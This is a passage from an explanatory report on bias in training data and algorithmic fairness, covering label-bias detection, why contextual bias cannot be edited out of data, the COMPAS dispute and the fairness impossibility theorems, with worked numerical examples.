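Flipping labels in B labels some similar people as successes and others as failures, so the model separates the two outcomes less well and the measure tends to rise. When the researchers injected each kind of bias, the matching measure generally moved and the other two stayed fairly steady, although separation difference barely changed in the reoffending data. The profile also helped to predict which repairs would work. Deleting the feature most closely tied to marital status made the income model much fairer, but the equivalent deletion had little effect on the fairness of the employment model, whose proxies were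 weak.

The profile has no thresholds for deciding when a value is too high, and its creators accept that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data on groups that really differ. In the college example, if B's trainees really did practise less and their test marks reflect it, a model will give them lower scores. Successful trainees from A will then outrank unsuccessful ones from B more often than successful trainees from B outrank unsuccessful ones from A, so separation difference can be high even though every label is right. Interpreting the measure of representation also requires outside information, because a group that makes up 20% of a dataset is underrepresented only if it makes up more than 20% of the target population.

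Other methods look for individual mistakes. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) estimate how strongly each training example affects a model's predictions, because a wrong label tends to conflict with the labels of similar examples. They flipped 20% of the labels for one class in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and found nearly 90% of the mislabelled images. In chest X-rays, mislabelled cases also had higher influence scores. But a mislabelled digit is easy to spot because most similar digits have the right label. If assessors fail half of B's competent trainees, wrong labels may be as common as right ones among similar people, and will be harder to spot.

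A second opinion on every case can help, even from an unreliable labeller. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) considers two labellers and sorts cases into two groups by a score. The six unknowns are each labeller's true and false positive rates and the true share of positives in each group. Each group also provides three observable quantities, six in total, which are how often each labeller says yes and how often both do. One can then calculate the unknowns exactly if the two groups have different true shares, each labeller has the same error rates in both groups, and the labellers' mistakes are independent given the true label.

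The college could not use A and B as the two groups, because that would assume that assessors make the same errors about both. It could instead divide B's trainees by their test marks and estimate the error rates for B alone. Even then, if both assessors overlooked the same competent people, perhaps because they relied on the same incomplete file, their agreement would make them seem more accurate than they were.

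Misdiagnosing bias can lead to the wrong remedy. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) examines what happens when developers overlook label bias and use a model to choose new training cases. Collecting more data can then increase the bias, and gaps in measured performance can make the wrong group appear disadvantaged. Uncertainty sampling, which requests labels for the cases the model is least sure about, appeared to be the fairest method when judged by the recorded labels but was actually the least fair. A college that suspects its assessors of bias would therefore do better to re-mark a sample of old work before paying them to assess more people.

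## Why can contextual bias not be removed from a dataset?

Once a developer has ruled out missing cases and wrong labels, what remains is an accurate record of an unequal society. The argument that editing this record cannot make it unbiased has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Data about people records the inequalities of the society they live in.
2. A developer who keeps the record as it is breaches a standard of justice.
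3. A developer who alters the record breaches the standard of fact.
4. Nobody has observed the just society that would supply the right values, and people disagree about what it would be like.
5. Therefore, no version of the data satisfies every reasonable standard.

The conclusion is broadly right, but every premise needs some qualification.

### Keeping the record

The argument applies to data on outcomes such as pay, schooling and illness, which often differ between groups for reasons that people can reasonably call unjust. It does not apply to data such as a list of blood groups, which records no injustice even though some blood groups are more common in some populations than in others.

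As with word embeddings, keeping such a record is unjust only if someone uses it in certain ways. *AI for health* (Varoquaux, 2025) gives the example of a model that learns from past salaries to recommend the right pay for each person, and so will repeat the practice of paying women less than equally qualified men.

A developer could therefore leave the data accurate and address injustice when making the decision. For example, an employer could predict what other companies would pay a woman and then raise that figure to close the pay gap. This is often sensible, but the employer still has to decide how much to add, which depends on the same disputed view of what is just.

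A lender can predict repayment as accurately as possible and then, where the law allows, take more risk on some loans for the sake of fairness. Its forecasts would remain correct. Rehak (2025) overlooks this option in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*. He argues that a credit system based on income can be either mathematically correct, in which case it reproduces the gender pay gap, or fair, in which case it is mathematically incorrect.

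### Altering the record of salaries

A hypothetical company has 100 male and 100 female engineers. On average, the men have ten years' experience and earn £60,000. The women average eight years' experience, because more of them took time off to raise children, and £54,000 in pay. Each year of experience adds £1,500 to a salary, so the difference in experience accounts for £3,000 of the £6,000 gap. The other £3,000 is the pay gap between men and women with the same experience.

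The company wants a model to recommend salaries for new engineers, and someone suggests correcting the data first. The table shows four possible corrections.

| Version of the data | Men's average | Women's average |
|---|---|---|
| What the company paid | £60,000 | £54,000 |
| Equal pay for equal experience, men's pay unchanged | £60,000 | £57,000 |
| Equal pay for equal experience, total pay unchanged | £58,500 | £55,500 |
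| No loss of pay from raising children either, men's pay unchanged | £60,000 | £60,000 |
| No loss of pay from raising children either, total pay unchanged | £57,000 | £57,000 |

All four corrections misstate what the company paid, and none is clearly right enough to justify that, because each depends on a view that people dispute. Someone who thinks employers should reward experience, however people came to have it, will accept a gap of £3,000, while someone who thinks women should not lose pay for raising children will accept no gap. Neither view determines whether a correction should lower the men's figures.

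People disagree more about equal pay when the jobs differ. Varoquaux asks whether Olympic-level gymnasts and football players should earn the same, and whether men and women with the same job description should. Many people who would answer yes to the second question would hesitate over the first, and they could not find the answer in salary records.

### Image results for "chief executive"

A company can sometimes show proportions that differ from those in society without recording anything false. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, note that women ran 5% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, in 2018, and ask whether image results for "CEO" should reflect that number. Google had recently changed its results to show a higher proportion of women. *Representation Bias in Data* (2022), which gives a later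 figure of 8.1%, reports that men still dominated the results for "CEO United States".

A page of 20 pictures that matched these figures would show one or two women, while an evenly divided page would show ten. All ten could be real chief executives with correct labels, so the search company would not have falsified anything. The evenly divided page would mislead only users who took it for a representative sample, as someone writing about who runs large companies might. A teacher preparing a careers lesson might only want to show pupils that women do the job too.

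It is also unclear which facts the results should match. A person who searches for "chief executive" may mean the heads of large American companies, or of companies of any size anywhere in the world. The share of women differs between these populations and changes over time. Suresh and Guttag say that a variety of people, including those affected, should judge the possible harms, even if their decision conflicts with perfectly accurate data. This is a reasonable way to choose a standard, but results that meet it will still fail to meet some of the other standards.

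### When the only correction is absurd

In the 2020–21 school year, school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order by surname, then took longer than expected to hire enough teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons. Stinson (2022) uses this case in *Fuck the Algorithm* to dispute the view that the way to fix a biased system is to fix its data. She attributes that view to Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist. The school boards' lists were accurate, so there were no errors in the data to fix.

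Stinson also describes supervising a university mathematics exam where alphabetical seating put about 80 students with surnames beginning with Z in the same hall. All but one were Asian. The hall had the same lighting, desks and paper as the others, so the seating disadvantaged nobody. The names were accurate in both cases, and the unfairness in Toronto came from using them to decide who would wait for a teacher.

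### A just society that nobody has observed

A developer could try to calculate what the data would have looked like in a just society. *What Is Fairness?* (2022) proposes a "fictitious, normatively desired" world, in which protected attributes such as sex and race have no causal effects. Researchers approximate this world by "warping" real data. They replace each outcome, and each feature that the protected attribute affects, with an estimate of its value in the fictitious world.

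*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) makes clear that the fictitious world excludes both direct and indirect effects. In the salary example, lower pay for equal experience is a direct effect of sex, and the loss of experience to childcare is an indirect one. Excluding both rules out the two corrections that leave a £3,000 gap, but does not by itself decide between £60,000 for everyone and £57,000 for everyone, because sex has no effect on pay in either case.

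An advantage of this approach is that several measures of fairness that conflict in the real world can all hold in the fictitious one. But *Privilege Scores* (2025) acknowledges that researchers have no access to that world and must approximate it from real data. They have to assume what causes what, and they cannot check the result against the fictitious world.

They also have to decide which attributes to protect. Protecting social class as well as sex would produce different salaries than protecting sex alone. Some effects of a protected attribute are not objectionable. Suresh and Guttag point out that predictions independent of group membership might make sense in hiring but not in medicine, where sex can matter to understanding a patient's symptoms. *Privilege Scores* describes its method as compatible with any precise definition of the fair world, so two teams with different definitions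 could produce different "fair" datasets from the same records. The method is useful for stating a standard openly and applying it consistently, but it cannot show that the standard is right.

### Two assumptions about what the data mean

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) shows mathematically how much depends on assumptions that the data cannot supply. It describes a decision using three "spaces", each a set of points with a distance between any two.

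- The *construct space* contains the qualities on which the decision-maker would like to base the decision. A college might want to know which applicants have "grit", or perseverance towards a goal. The distance between two applicants in this space is how different they truly are in the respects that matter for the task.
- The *observed space* contains what the college can record, such as answers to a questionnaire about grit.
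- The *decision space* contains the possible outcomes, such as admission and rejection, or a predicted grade.

A decision process *f* is *fair*, in their terms, if it treats similar people similarly. For two chosen thresholds *ε* and *ε′*, this means that for any two people *x* and *y*:

if the distance between *x* and *y* in the construct space is at most *ε*, the distance between *f*(*x*) and *f*(*y*) in the decision space is at most *ε′*

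A process is *non-discriminatory* if it does not distort the distances between groups much more than the distances within them. The college cannot observe the construct space, so it cannot check either property directly and has to rely on assumptions.

One assumption is "what you see is what you get", meaning that distances in the observed space match the true ones to within a small error. A college that assumes this treats test scores and school grades as a reliable guide to ability. The other is "we're all equal", meaning that every group has nearly the same distribution of the qualities that matter. A college that assumes this treats any gap between the groups' scores as a distortion.

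Under the "what you see is what you get" assumption, Friedler and colleagues prove that a college can be fair by giving similar decisions to applicants with similar records. Suppose two applicants' true abilities differ by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. If recording changes this difference by at most 0.01, and the decision rule changes it by at most another 0.02, the decisions will differ by at most 0.08. This result applies to graded decisions, such as predicted marks. If a college can only accept or reject, and applicants can be arbitrarily alike, any cutoff will separate two nearly identical people.

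Under the assumption that "we're all equal", they prove that a college can avoid discrimination between groups by giving every group nearly the same distribution of decisions. The proof holds however badly the records distort people's abilities, because the groups are assumed to have similar abilities and they receive similar decisions. The proof doesn't cover how individuals are treated, so a college could meet the condition by drawing lots to admit the same share of each group.

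No rule works under both assumptions when the groups differ in the recorded data. The table shows what happens if group A applicants score 70 on average and group B applicants score 60.

| Assumption | True average ability | Admitting by score | Admitting equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| What you see is what you get | A 70, B 60 | Fair | Turns away A applicants who are abler than some B applicants it admits |
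| We're all equal | A 70, B 70 | Turns away B applicants who are as able as some A applicants it admits | Non-discriminatory |

If both groups had scored 70, both assumptions could have been true and the two rules would have given similar results. The conflict arises only when the data differ between groups, which is also when people complain of contextual bias.

### Why data cannot choose between them

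As with the trade trainees' records, the scores alone cannot show how much of the gap is real, but outside evidence can help. Friedler and colleagues cite research showing that verbal questions in the SAT, a US college admissions test, function differently for African-American students, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of their ability. If the college wants to know what applicants can do now, this is measurement bias, and a better test could reduce it.

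But even with a better test, the college would still have to decide which ability it ought to care about. Friedler and colleagues describe three possible policies. The college could admit the students with the highest achievement when they apply. It could look for innate potential, regardless of upbringing. Or it could act as a social equaliser and judge applicants as if they had all come from the same class background.

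If the college chooses to be an equaliser, even a perfect test of present ability will give it distorted information, because it wants to know what applicants could have done in a more equal society. Friedler and colleagues use the term *structural bias* for any distortion between the construct and the record that affects groups differently. In this report's terms, the same gap in scores can be measurement bias or contextual bias, depending on which construct the college chose.

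"We're all equal" can also be a policy instead of a factual belief. Under this policy, the college should treat the groups as equal even if they differ today, because the causes of any difference, such as the quality of neighbourhood schools, are outside applicants' control. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but better data could refute only the factual belief, since the policy makes no claim about how able the applicants are.

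Friedler and colleagues connect this to the economist John Roemer, who argues that people should answer for their own effort and choices but not for the circumstances of their birth. People who accept this principle can still disagree about when responsibility begins. A college has reason to take applicants' school grades at face value if it thinks they are responsible for them by age 17, but not if it thinks their schooling was still a matter of luck.

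The theorems follow quickly from the assumptions, and Friedler and colleagues regard their definitions and set-up as the main contribution. In practice, leaving data unaltered is not a neutral choice, because a developer who trains a model on unaltered scores to judge ability has adopted "what you see is what you get", whether or not they meant to.

### A scale between the two assumptions

Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, give simpler, exact versions of the two assumptions. With *Y* as the true value, *Y′* as the recorded one and *g* as the person's group, they are:

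we're all equal: *Y* is independent of *g*

what you see is what you get: *Y′* = *Y*

Yeom and Tschantz object to *disparity amplification*, which occurs when a model's predictions differ between groups by more than the truth does. If the groups are truly equal, a model can avoid it only by giving both groups favourable predictions at the same rate. If the records are accurate, a model will avoid it if people with the same recorded outcome get each prediction equally often in both groups. Two people who agree that a model should not amplify disparities can therefore disagree about how to test it if they hold different beliefs about the data.

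Since neither assumption is likely to hold exactly in practice, Yeom and Tschantz propose a scale between them:

true gap = *α* × recorded gap

*α* is the true gap divided by the recorded gap, so it is 0 if none of the recorded gap is real and 1 if all of it is. Suppose that records show reoffending rates of 40% in one group and 20% in another. If *α* is 0.6, the true gap is 12 percentage points, and a model whose predicted rates for the two groups differ by more than that amplifies the disparity. Setting *α* too high would permit such a model, while setting it too low would reduce accuracy. If the true gap was 12 points, a model required to predict no gap could be at most 94% accurate, averaged over the two groups, however good its information.

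The scale runs only from 0 to 1, so it cannot describe records that understate a difference, as health spending understated the greater needs of Black patients in the American study. A larger problem is how to choose *α*. Yeom and Tschantz suggest "social research and public dialogue", but these answer different questions. Research might show that police errors account for 40% of the recorded gap, but it could not show whether a real gap caused by past injustice should count against anyone. Two people could both settle on 0.6, one because of police errors and the other because of past injustice, and not realise that they disagree.

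### Choosing what to record

Data would reflect someone's purposes even in a perfectly equal society. Rehak gives the example of a ride-hailing company, whose database will include cars, drivers, ratings and prices but probably not the drivers' happiness, which would interest a trade union, or the type of tyres they use, which would interest a repair shop. A city that measures air pollution has to choose which particle sizes to detect and whether to put the sensors in streets, parks or kindergartens. Rehak argues that a predictive policing system would mainly identify business and financial districts as future hot spots if it took account of the value of the damage as well as the type and place of each crime.

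Rehak is right that every dataset reflects choices, because nobody can record everything. But an omission is not necessarily an error or an injustice. The ride-hailing database may be accurate about prices and adequate for organising rides. His examples show only that no dataset suits every purpose, not that every dataset is biased for the purpose it was made for.

Waters and Honenberger reach a similar conclusion by considering what a completely symmetrical dataset would be like. The more symmetries a dataset has, the less each new row adds to the others. To remove every asymmetry, a lender would have to make repayment equally common at every income, in every occupation and in every district, and the data would then be useless for predicting who will repay. This is a good reason to want data with some bias in the neutral sense, but it does not rule out removing only the objectionable asymmetries.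 The obstacle to that is disagreement about which asymmetries are objectionable and what should replace them.

Astronomical data seems to be a counterexample to the claim that all data is biased, and Rehak accepts that choices about weather and astronomical data are less contested. A catalogue of stars can have collection bias. Telescopes detect bright stars more easily than faint ones, so a simple count will overstate the share that are bright. But astronomers can estimate this effect and correct for it, because the true share is a matter of fact. Nobody thinks stars ought to be equally bright, so the catalogue has no contextual bias to remove. The counterexample succeeds, so the argument should be limited to data about people and the things that affect how they fare.

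### Unbiased for what?

Varoquaux holds that health AI needs unbiased data and that such data cannot exist. He says there is no absolute notion of unbiased data, only data "well suited to a particular goal". In one of his examples, people who have spent two days in hospital are in worse health than people who did not go, so a careless analyst might conclude that hospitals are dangerous. The patients were already ill when they arrived, so the records are a poor guide to whether treatment helped, though they could be a good guide to how ill patients are after two days.

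Data can therefore be unbiased for a stated population and quantity. A well-designed random sample can give an unbiased estimate for a much larger population. The engineering company's payroll is an unbiased record of what it paid its 200 engineers, but it is not an unbiased guide to what the company should pay, because nobody has recorded that.

If an outcome differs between groups but should not under a reasonable standard of justice, no dataset can both record the outcome accurately and show the equality the standard requires. If people hold reasonable standards that require different values, no altered dataset can satisfy all of them.

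This is logically unavoidable because the women's average salary cannot be both £54,000 and £60,000. But it limits only what a developer can achieve by editing data. If the company starts to pay men and women equally, its future payrolls can accurately show equal pay.

Some datasets are worse than others, even though none is free of bias. Calling a dataset "biased" therefore distinguishes it from others only if we say which standard it breaches and by how much. Without that detail, developers could use the fact that all data is biased as an excuse to do nothing. Suresh and Guttag complain that "biased data" already covers too many problems to help anyone solve them. For example, a payroll with a £6,000 pay gap and hundreds of clerical errors is worse than one with only the gap, and someone can correct the errors.

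Stinson also distinguishes where a bias is located from who is responsible for it. Following the philosopher Heather Douglas, she calls people reckless if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and negligent if they are unaware of a risk they should have noticed. Street Bump, an app that used smartphones to detect bumps in roads so that a city could plan repairs, favoured wealthier neighbourhoods because more people there had smartphones. Stinson treats this as an accident. She is harsher about Wu and Zhang, who in 2016 trained a model on identity photographs to predict "criminality" from people's faces. She calls their work negligent because there was already plenty of evidence that criminal justice systems often discriminate in deciding whom to suspect, charge and convict. Although they could not have made the justice system fair, they could have chosen not to use its convictions to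 label faces as criminal.

### Bias or power?

Some critics prefer to talk about power instead of bias. In 2015 it emerged that Facebook's software had failed to recognise the names of hundreds of Indigenous people in North America as real, and that the company had cancelled their accounts. In *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021) accept that biased training data may have been part of the problem. But adding more Indigenous names would not settle who decides what counts as a real name, or whether Facebook needs a real-name policy at all.

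Miceli and colleagues want researchers to ask who owns the data, whose categories it uses and under what conditions people label it. Labellers often work for low wages and follow definitions set by managers and clients, so it is misleading to blame faulty labels only on their personal prejudices. When a company calls a system "debiased", Miceli and colleagues ask according to whom, and for whom. They also cite Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum, who call the focus on bias "a seductive diversion". If society is biased, the work of removing bias from data never ends, and it can distract people from asking whether to build the system at all.

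For example, adding more photographs of darker-skinned people to a face recognition dataset may make the software more accurate for them, but may also make it easier for the police to track them. Leavy and colleagues quote the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, who asks what it means to be more accurately identifiable "in an unjust set of social relations". They add that efforts to balance datasets have led to unethical data collection.

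The critique strengthens the premise that people disagree about the right values, and adds that the people who choose those values are rarely the people the data describe. But Miceli and colleagues go too far when they say that data never represents an absolute truth. Women who complain of unequal pay need the payroll to be right about what they earned. If the payroll record were only one worldview among many, their employer could reply with another. Similarly, showing that the American hospital's algorithm was using the wrong label required comparing patients' costs with their health, and a study of who held power would not have been enough.

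Miceli and colleagues call for cooperation between the two approaches, not an end to research on bias. Their strongest point is that the decision about whether to use a system should come before any attempt to fix bias in its data. For example, if a city decides that its police should not use face recognition, it has no need to balance the training photographs.

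## What do the impossibility theorems prove?

The argument about contextual bias relies on the fact that people disagree about what is just. Several theorems have similar-sounding conclusions but don't need that premise. They prove that a model cannot satisfy certain fairness measures at the same time when base rates differ between groups, and that nobody can process a dataset so that every later use of it will be fair. The theorems are about models and data processing, so they do not prove that all data is biased.

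### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known theorems grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending, which gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10 and labels scores of 4 or below "low" risk. In May 2016, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by the US news organisation ProPublica, compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with defendants' records over the next two years. ProPublica counted defendants as flagged if they scored above 4, and as reoffending if they were arrested again.

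| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |

ProPublica objected to COMPAS's errors. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool had flagged 45% of Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% of white defendants (349 of 1,488). Among those who did reoffend, it had failed to flag 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants.

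Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, looked instead at the defendants the tool had flagged. By ProPublica's figures, 63% of the flagged Black defendants and 59% of the flagged white defendants reoffended, so a flag meant roughly the same risk for both groups. ProPublica's and Northpointe's figures can both be calculated from the same table.

ProPublica made a mistake in assembling its data, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). The mistake raised the overall reoffending rate in the data from 36.2% to 45.1% and changed the share of people flagged as high risk who reoffended. But it had little effect on the error rates that ProPublica criticised.

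### Why both sides could be right

The two findings are connected by arithmetic, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed. The connection involves four quantities, each calculated separately for each group:

- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool flags anyway.
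- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people who reoffend whom the tool misses.

They always satisfy the equation

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend and the tool correctly flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the number of false positives is *pN*(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing that by (1 − *p*)*N*, the number of people who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

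If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different *p*, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool catches nobody or never flags anyone wrongly. The table shows an example with 3,000 people in each group. The base rates are 40% and 20%, like those in the college's records, and both groups have a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 1,200 | 600 |
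| Of these, flagged | 840 | 420 |
| People who do not reoffend | 1,800 | 2,400 |
| Of these, flagged | 560 | 280 |
| False positive rate | 31% | 12% |

A flag is right 60% of the time in both groups, and the tool misses 30% of reoffenders in both. Yet people who would not reoffend are nearly three times as likely to be flagged in A as in B. Group A has twice as many correct flags, so it also has twice as many wrong ones, and it has fewer people who would not reoffend for them to fall on.

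A developer can choose where the inequality appears. To bring A's false positive rate down to B's while keeping PPV at 0.6, the tool would have to miss 74% of A's reoffenders. If it had A's error rates in both groups, a flag would be right 60% of the time in A but only 36% in B. Chouldechova calculated that equalising COMPAS's false positive rates by the first method would raise the share of Black reoffenders it misses from 28% to about 70%. In at least some cases she would prefer to let PPV differ, since even a small difference allows many more combinations of error rates.

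The choice matters because a flag can harm or help the person flagged. If a flag added ten months to a sentence, the gap in COMPAS's false positive rates would add an average of 2.1 months more to the sentences of Black defendants who did not reoffend than to those of white defendants who did not. If a flag led to extra help instead, the same gap could benefit Black defendants. Longer criminal records do not fully explain the gap. After adjusting for age, sex, number of previous offences and seriousness of the charge, Chouldechova found that the odds of a wrong flag were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

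### The same conflict in risk scores

Changing the threshold for a flag would not avoid the problem, because a similar conflict affects the scores themselves. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered scores that estimate a probability, and three conditions that such scores might meet:

- *Calibration within groups*: of the people in each group with a score of 0.3, 30% reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
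- *Balance for the negative class*: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- *Balance for the positive class*: people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that scores can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. The proof is short. Calibration makes the average score in each group equal to its base rate. Let *x* be the average score of people who do not reoffend and *y* the average score of people who do. The balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups, so with base rates of 40% and 20%,

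0.6*x* + 0.4*y* = 0.4

0.8*x* + 0.2*y* = 0.2

The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which means everyone who reoffends gets a score of 1 and everyone else gets 0. If both groups had a base rate of 40%, the two equations would be identical and many values of *x* and *y* would satisfy them. Giving everyone a score of 0.4 would meet all three conditions, though it would not help a judge tell defendants apart. Equal base rates make it possible to meet the conditions without perfect prediction, but they don't ensure that a particular model does.

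The theorem applies to a judge's estimates as much as to an algorithm's. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which scores can nearly meet all three conditions only if the groups have nearly equal base rates or prediction is nearly perfect.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculated how large the violations have to be. For scores that are calibrated across the whole population,

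imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × (A's share of reoffenders − A's share of everyone else)

The left side adds up the differences between the groups, giving more weight to outcomes and scores that are common in both. Mean squared error is the average squared difference between a person's score and their outcome, which is 1 if they reoffend and 0 if they don't. If groups A and B are the same size and have base rates of 40% and 20%, A accounts for 67% of reoffenders and 43% of everyone else, a difference of 0.24. With a mean squared error of 0.15, the total is 0.24 × 0.15 = 0.036. Reducing the error to 0.10 reduces the total to 0.024.

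Accuracy and fairness are therefore less opposed than people often suppose. A change that leaves accuracy unchanged can only exchange one violation for another, while a change that makes the scores less accurate increases the total violation. But violations in opposite directions cancel out, so two large violations can have a small total. Elzayn and Goldin also give an example in which imperfect predictions of a quantity meet both kinds of condition even though the groups' averages differ. The theorem for yes-or-no outcomes therefore doesn't automatically apply to predictions of quantities such as salaries.

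### Can anyone make data fair for every later use?

These theorems concern what a model can do with a given dataset. A more ambitious idea is to process the data once, so that anything people later build from it will be fair. A regulator or data owner could then release the processed version without checking each use.

Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, proved that this is impossible in general. A *data representation* is a rule that converts each person's record into a new form, which is all that later users see. It might be a list of numbers or a simple category. The researchers asked whether a representation could make every decision rule built on it fair, even a rule designed by someone who wanted to discriminate. They mainly used two fairness measures:

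- *Demographic parity*: the same share of each group gets a favourable decision.
- *Equalised odds*: the false positive rate is the same in both groups, and so is the false negative rate.

Demographic parity fails when the pool of applicants changes. In Lechner and colleagues' example, the curated data covers 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from another, but a local bank branch gets 80 loan applicants from the first group and 37 from the second. Suppose the representation reduces each record to "steady income" or "irregular income", and half of each group in the curated data has a steady income. Any lending rule based on these labels then satisfies parity on that data. For example, a bank that lends only to people with steady incomes would approve half of each group.

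If 60 of the branch's 80 applicants from the first group have steady incomes, but only 10 of its 37 from the second do, the same rule approves 75% of one group and 27% of the other. Parity fails because the people who apply to this branch differ from those in the curated data. The different group sizes alone would not have caused this, because parity compares rates.

The proof uses an extreme case of this. Any rule that does not give everyone the same answer must accept some kind of person in one group and reject some kind of person in the other. In a pool of only these two kinds of people, it accepts everyone from the first group and nobody from the second. Only a representation that makes everyone look identical can prevent this, and such a representation would be useless. The proof allows any conceivable pool, however, so it does not show that parity will fail badly when a new pool closely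 resembles the old one.

### Two tasks, one representation

Equalised odds can fail even if the pool never changes. A bank might use the representation to predict who will repay a loan, while a landlord uses it to predict who will pay the rent. Of 1,000 people in group A, 800 would repay a loan, compared with 600 of 1,000 in group D. In both groups, 90% of those who would repay a loan would also pay their rent, as would 40% of those who wouldn't repay one.

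To be perfectly accurate for both users, the representation has to let each identify exactly the right people. But then either could use the other's rule. If the bank used the landlord's rule, it would wrongly reject 10% of good borrowers and wrongly accept 40% of bad ones in both groups, which satisfies equalised odds. If the landlord used the bank's rule, he would wrongly reject 80 of A's 800 good tenants, or 10%, and 160 of D's 700 good tenants, or 23%.

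Lechner and colleagues prove that this cannot be avoided by choosing different numbers, except in trivial cases. Each person would pay both the loan and the rent, only the loan, only the rent, or neither. Equalised odds in both directions fixes the ratios between these four categories, which determine what share of a group would repay a loan and what share would pay the rent, so both shares must be the same in A and D. The trivial cases are those where the shares are in fact the same, or where the two tasks are the same, perhaps with the answers reversed.

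This theorem rules out a guarantee against misuse, but fair use is still possible. If a bank and a landlord each used their own perfectly accurate rule, they would make no errors and so would satisfy equalised odds.

Lechner and colleagues also show why a data owner cannot certify features one at a time. Half of each group might answer "yes" to each of two yes-or-no questions, so that neither answer alone indicates a person's group. But if everyone in A gives the same answer to both questions and everyone in D gives different answers, the two answers together identify the person's group exactly.

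### What is still possible

Fairness is easier to guarantee when the data owner knows how people will use the data. Lechner and colleagues accept that a representation can ensure demographic parity for a known pool of people, and that most of the earlier successes they discuss relied on knowing the pool. Methods for equalised odds also need the labels for the task. But few pools stay fixed. A university's applicants, for example, can change every year.

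Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, found a partial solution for data owners who don't know the task. They measured how well a representation hides people's groups and how well it predicts the outcome that a later user cares about. Let *α* and *β* measure its shortfall on each, where 0 is perfect. They proved that each of seven measures of unfairness is at most

*C* × (the larger of *α* and *β*)

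where *C* depends on the measure, the base rates and the sizes of the groups. The measures include versions of demographic parity, equalised odds and calibration. In tests on tables, photographs and images of faces, predictions became fairer even for tasks that the researchers had not used to create the representation.

The guarantee has three limits. It assumes that the people in the data come from the same population as the people later users make decisions about, so it does not contradict the bank branch example. When base rates differ, *α* and *β* cannot both be zero. Perfectly hiding group membership also limits accuracy, just as requiring equal predictions did in Yeom and Tschantz's account. With two groups of equal size and base rates of 40% and 20%, accuracy cannot exceed 90%.

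The guarantee is also weak for tasks that the representation predicts badly. Shen and colleagues reply that such inaccurate predictions are unlikely to be used. But courts used COMPAS, which ProPublica found was right only 61% of the time. Still, the result is useful to a data owner who can accept a known amount of unfairness.

### Newer theorems

Hiding people's groups can create unequal errors. Suppose a rule flags 30% of group A and 30% of group B, each with 1,000 people, and makes as few mistakes as possible. If A has 400 reoffenders and B has 200, the rule misses 100 reoffenders in A and none in B. It also wrongly flags 100 people in B and none in A. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) proves more generally that removing group information from a representation conflicts with equalised odds and with calibration when outcomes differ between groups.

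Smola and Smola (2026) show in *The Pokémon Theorem* that when base rates differ, features have no predictive value if they reveal nothing about a person's group, either overall or among people with the same outcome. If people who reoffend had an average score of 0.7 and everyone else 0.3 in both groups, the overall averages would be 0.46 in A and 0.38 in B. The overall averages can match only if reoffenders and everyone else have the same average score, and the same reasoning applies to the rest of the distribution. Features that only partly hide the group can still be informative, and Smola and Smola derive the best available compromise.

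Smola and Smola's main theorem is that if the groups' data differ at all, then however many fairness measures a developer checks, there is always another that shows a difference. Unlike the earlier theorems, this one holds even when base rates are equal. They conclude that unfairness "originates in the data, not in the algorithm".

That conclusion goes further than the proof. In the theorem, a violated measure can be any average that differs between the groups, including one that has no effect on anyone. A dataset that accurately records men's and women's heights would violate a measure comparing average height. The theorem does show that passing a finite list of tests cannot rule out every difference between groups, but someone still has to judge whether the remaining differences are unfair.

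*No-Free-Fairness* (2026) traces limits on fairness to the task, the learning algorithm and the design of the model, rather than to conflicts between measures. It extends the analysis to systems that generate content as well as those that classify people.

### Do the theorems show that all data is biased?

These theorems hold even when the data is unbiased. Kleinberg and colleagues make no assumption about where the data came from, so their result also applies to a perfect record of a just society. If a disease affected 40% of older people and 20% of younger people, calibration and balance would conflict for an imperfect test, even if doctors had diagnosed everyone correctly and nobody had treated anyone unfairly. A conflict between fairness measures is therefore not evidence that the data is biased.

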